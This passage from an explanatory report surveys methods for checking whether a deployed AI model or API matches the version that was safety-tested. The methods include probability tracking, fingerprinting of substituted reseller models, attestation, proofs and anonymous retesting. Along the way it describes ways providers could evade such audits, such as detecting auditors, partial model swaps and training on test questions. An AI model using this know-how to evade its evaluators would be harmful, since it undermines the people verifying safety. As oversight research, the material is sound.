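Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities that some services report for possible next tokens. The researchers sent only the letter "x" and requested one token in reply. Because the reported probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, they averaged the values over repeated requests and compared the averages.

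On small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The researchers also monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, so nobody outside those companies knows how many were real changes to a model.

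Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, reported these probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own interface.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without the probabilities. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a model gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but it alternates between the tied tokens on a border input. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. In a test on 131 services, the method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

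A very sensitive test also detects changes that don't matter. New chips or updated server software can shift the probabilities slightly, and neither method can distinguish these shifts from the effects of retraining. If Larch trained its chatbot for two more weeks after a safety test, either method would probably reveal a change, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether the chatbot had become better at cyberattacks.

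### Substituted and mixed models

Researchers have found stronger signs of substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer models at lower prices or in countries where the developers do not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by fingerprinting, which involves sending a model chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models.

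Eleven of the 24 resold models failed the identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official models. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprinting can misidentify a model, so the researchers treated a match with a different model as evidence, but not proof, of substitution. They warned that a service that passes once may change later.

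A provider that replaces only some answers is harder to catch. It might send one request in ten to a cheaper model, and an outsider looking at any single answer would notice nothing unusual. Honest providers also differ in how they run the same model, for example in their randomness settings and default system prompts. A test that allows for these differences may miss a few substituted answers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by scoring each answer separately. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computer and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An unusual setting tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that are still extremely surprising. In one set-up, a service failed if it gave more than 5 such answers out of 200.

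In simulations, a provider replaced 10% of its answers. With 200 requests, the new test caught the replacements at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the short-answer set-ups used to compare methods, versions of model equality testing and of another test never caught them. The new test's false alarm rate was at most about 7% on each of 26 real services that appeared to be honest.

The test was worst at detecting answers from the previous release of the same model. When these made up 10% of the answers, one set-up detected them only 33% of the time. Another detected them just 7% of the time, even when they made up 25%. Services that ran the model with 4-bit weights, a strong form of quantisation, almost always passed when answers were short. But a provider that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of the time, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean a provider has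 swapped the model.

The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a different test whose requests look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a provider to spot the auditor and switch to the claimed model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how models use tools, since two models could write similar text but choose different actions.

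### Commitments and attestation

Developers can offer stronger evidence without publishing their weights. The simplest method, called a commitment, is to publish a hash of a closed model's weights when the test begins. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it prevents the developer from later presenting a different file as the tested one. A regulator with access to the company's servers could check the released model against the hash, but customers could not, because they cannot see which weights produced the responses they receive.

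Remote attestation can show that. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the chip calculates hashes of the code and data it loads and signs a report about them. For a tested model, the process could work like this:

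1. The evaluator runs its test inside the protected area and records the hashes of the weights and software.
2. After release, the developer runs the product on the same kind of chip, which signs a report of the hashes with its own secret key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for that key.
3. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the hashes with the evaluator's and encrypts its requests so that only that protected area can read them.

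Without the encryption, a developer could show the report from one machine and answer from another. If all three steps work, the customer knows that a genuine chip has loaded the tested files. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks this way, acknowledges the dependence on hardware makers and cites a practical attack on such chips called BadRAM.

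*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the same hardware can hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer during a test, which would make it harder to tune the model to the test. It warns that the encryption and extra communication could slow the chip. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator.

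A developer can also attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing mathematically that it came from the committed weights without revealing them. These proofs take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. By 2024, researchers could prove an answer from a 13-billion-parameter language model in several minutes, according to Chauvin and colleagues, who still considered this far too slow for a busy service. Other methods need less computation, such as SVIP, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as linking a particular output to a particular model.

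### The same weights in a different product

Proof that the weights match would not have distinguished Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different filters.

Artificial Analysis has measured how much the rest of the set-up matters for models with published weights. It runs the official weights on its own computers and compares the results with those from services that sell access to the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some services scored 22% on a test of tool use with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while its own copy scored 37%. Some services handled the model's tool calls differently. With GLM-5.2, the services with the tightest limits on answer length scored at most half as much as Artificial Analysis's copy on hard science questions.

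Mistakes and tampering can have similar effects. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On three occasions that year, users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash of the weights could have stayed the same in all of these cases.

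Attestation could cover more than the weights if the chip also measured the system prompt, effort setting, filters and any router that chooses between models. Filters often run on separate machines, which would need their own attestation reports. Every update would change the hashes, including an urgent fix to a filter that attackers had learned to evade. Someone would then have to decide whether the evaluator's result still applied, just as they would after further training.

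Comparing answers can reveal changes in settings, but changes in safeguards are easy to miss. An auditor that asks only for continuations of Wikipedia articles will not notice that a developer has removed a filter for questions about viruses. The auditor has to include prompts that should trigger the filter and prompts that should come close to triggering it.

### Retesting, buying anonymously and keeping a copy

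An evaluator can also repeat its original test on the released product, as ARC Prize did with o3. This measures the score directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out whether a small change in wording matters. But it can miss changes the test doesn't cover, and a modest difference in scores may be due to chance. If a model gets about half of its answers right, its scores on two different sets of 400 questions could easily differ by up to 7 percentage points.

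Asking the same questions several times reduces the noise. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* calls for 3 to 25 repeats, depending on the test, and a 95% confidence interval for each result. The company publishes the software and settings of each reference copy, and for some models the exact revision of the weights. It dates each result because a provider can change its service afterward.

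If the first test ran on the developer's servers, the developer may have since trained on the questions, which could raise the second score and hide a real decline. The evaluator can guard against this by reserving some questions for the retest.

A developer could also give known evaluators better service than ordinary customers get. George Cameron of Artificial Analysis told the podcast Latent Space that his company has a "mystery shopper policy", under which it runs tests through accounts that developers cannot link to it. The developers know about the policy. Zhang and colleagues likewise did not contact the resellers during their audit, because a warning could have led them to change what they served.

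Anonymous buyers can get only what is sold to the public, which excludes helpful-only models and products restricted to selected customers. A developer might also recognise questions from a well-known benchmark even if it did not recognise the account.

Keeping a working copy of the tested version avoids some of these problems. The evaluator could give the old and new versions the same prompts on the same day, including prompts nobody thought of during the original test. It could also run both at the same effort to see whether a drop came from the weights or the settings, which outsiders could not do with o3. The developer would have to keep the old version available, or let someone else store weights that it wants to protect from theft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and confirm facts to each side. This intermediary could hold the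 copy, but developers would have to give up some control.

### Which check detects which change

| Method | Changed weights | Changed effort, tools or system prompt | Changed filters | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Any change | No | No | The developer, by sharing the tested files and publishing the released ones |
| Comparing answers | Large changes, and some small ones | Often, but the cause is unclear | Only if the prompts trigger them | Nobody after release, if the evaluator saved answers from its test |
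| Tracking token probabilities | Even very small changes | Changes that affect the first token | Rarely | The provider, by reporting the probabilities |
| Attestation | Any change | If the chip measures them | If the chips running them produce reports | The developer and the chip maker |
| Proof for each answer | Any change | Only what the proof covers | Only what the proof covers | The developer |
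| Retest after release | If the score changes | If the score changes | If the test covers them | Nobody, if the product is on sale |
| Anonymous purchase | Depends on the test used | Depends on the test used | Depends on the test used | Nobody, if the product is on sale |
| Stored copy | Most changes, including on new tests | Yes, if the copy includes the settings | Yes, if the copy includes the filters | The developer, or whoever holds the copy |

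An evaluator can start with the cheap methods and use the expensive ones only when something looks wrong. Chauvin and colleagues recommend starting with checks of token probabilities, which can run every hour, and investigating more fully if they find a change. For a closed chatbot like Larch's, the evaluator could save a few hundred answers during the safety test, then buy access anonymously on release day and ask the same questions again. If the answers differed, it could repeat the relevant safety tests and ask Larch what had changed.

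This would not work for the version without safeguards, because Larch does not sell it. To check whether that version had become more dangerous since the test, an evaluator would need Larch's permission or a legal right of access, such as the one the EU Code gives independent evaluators after release.
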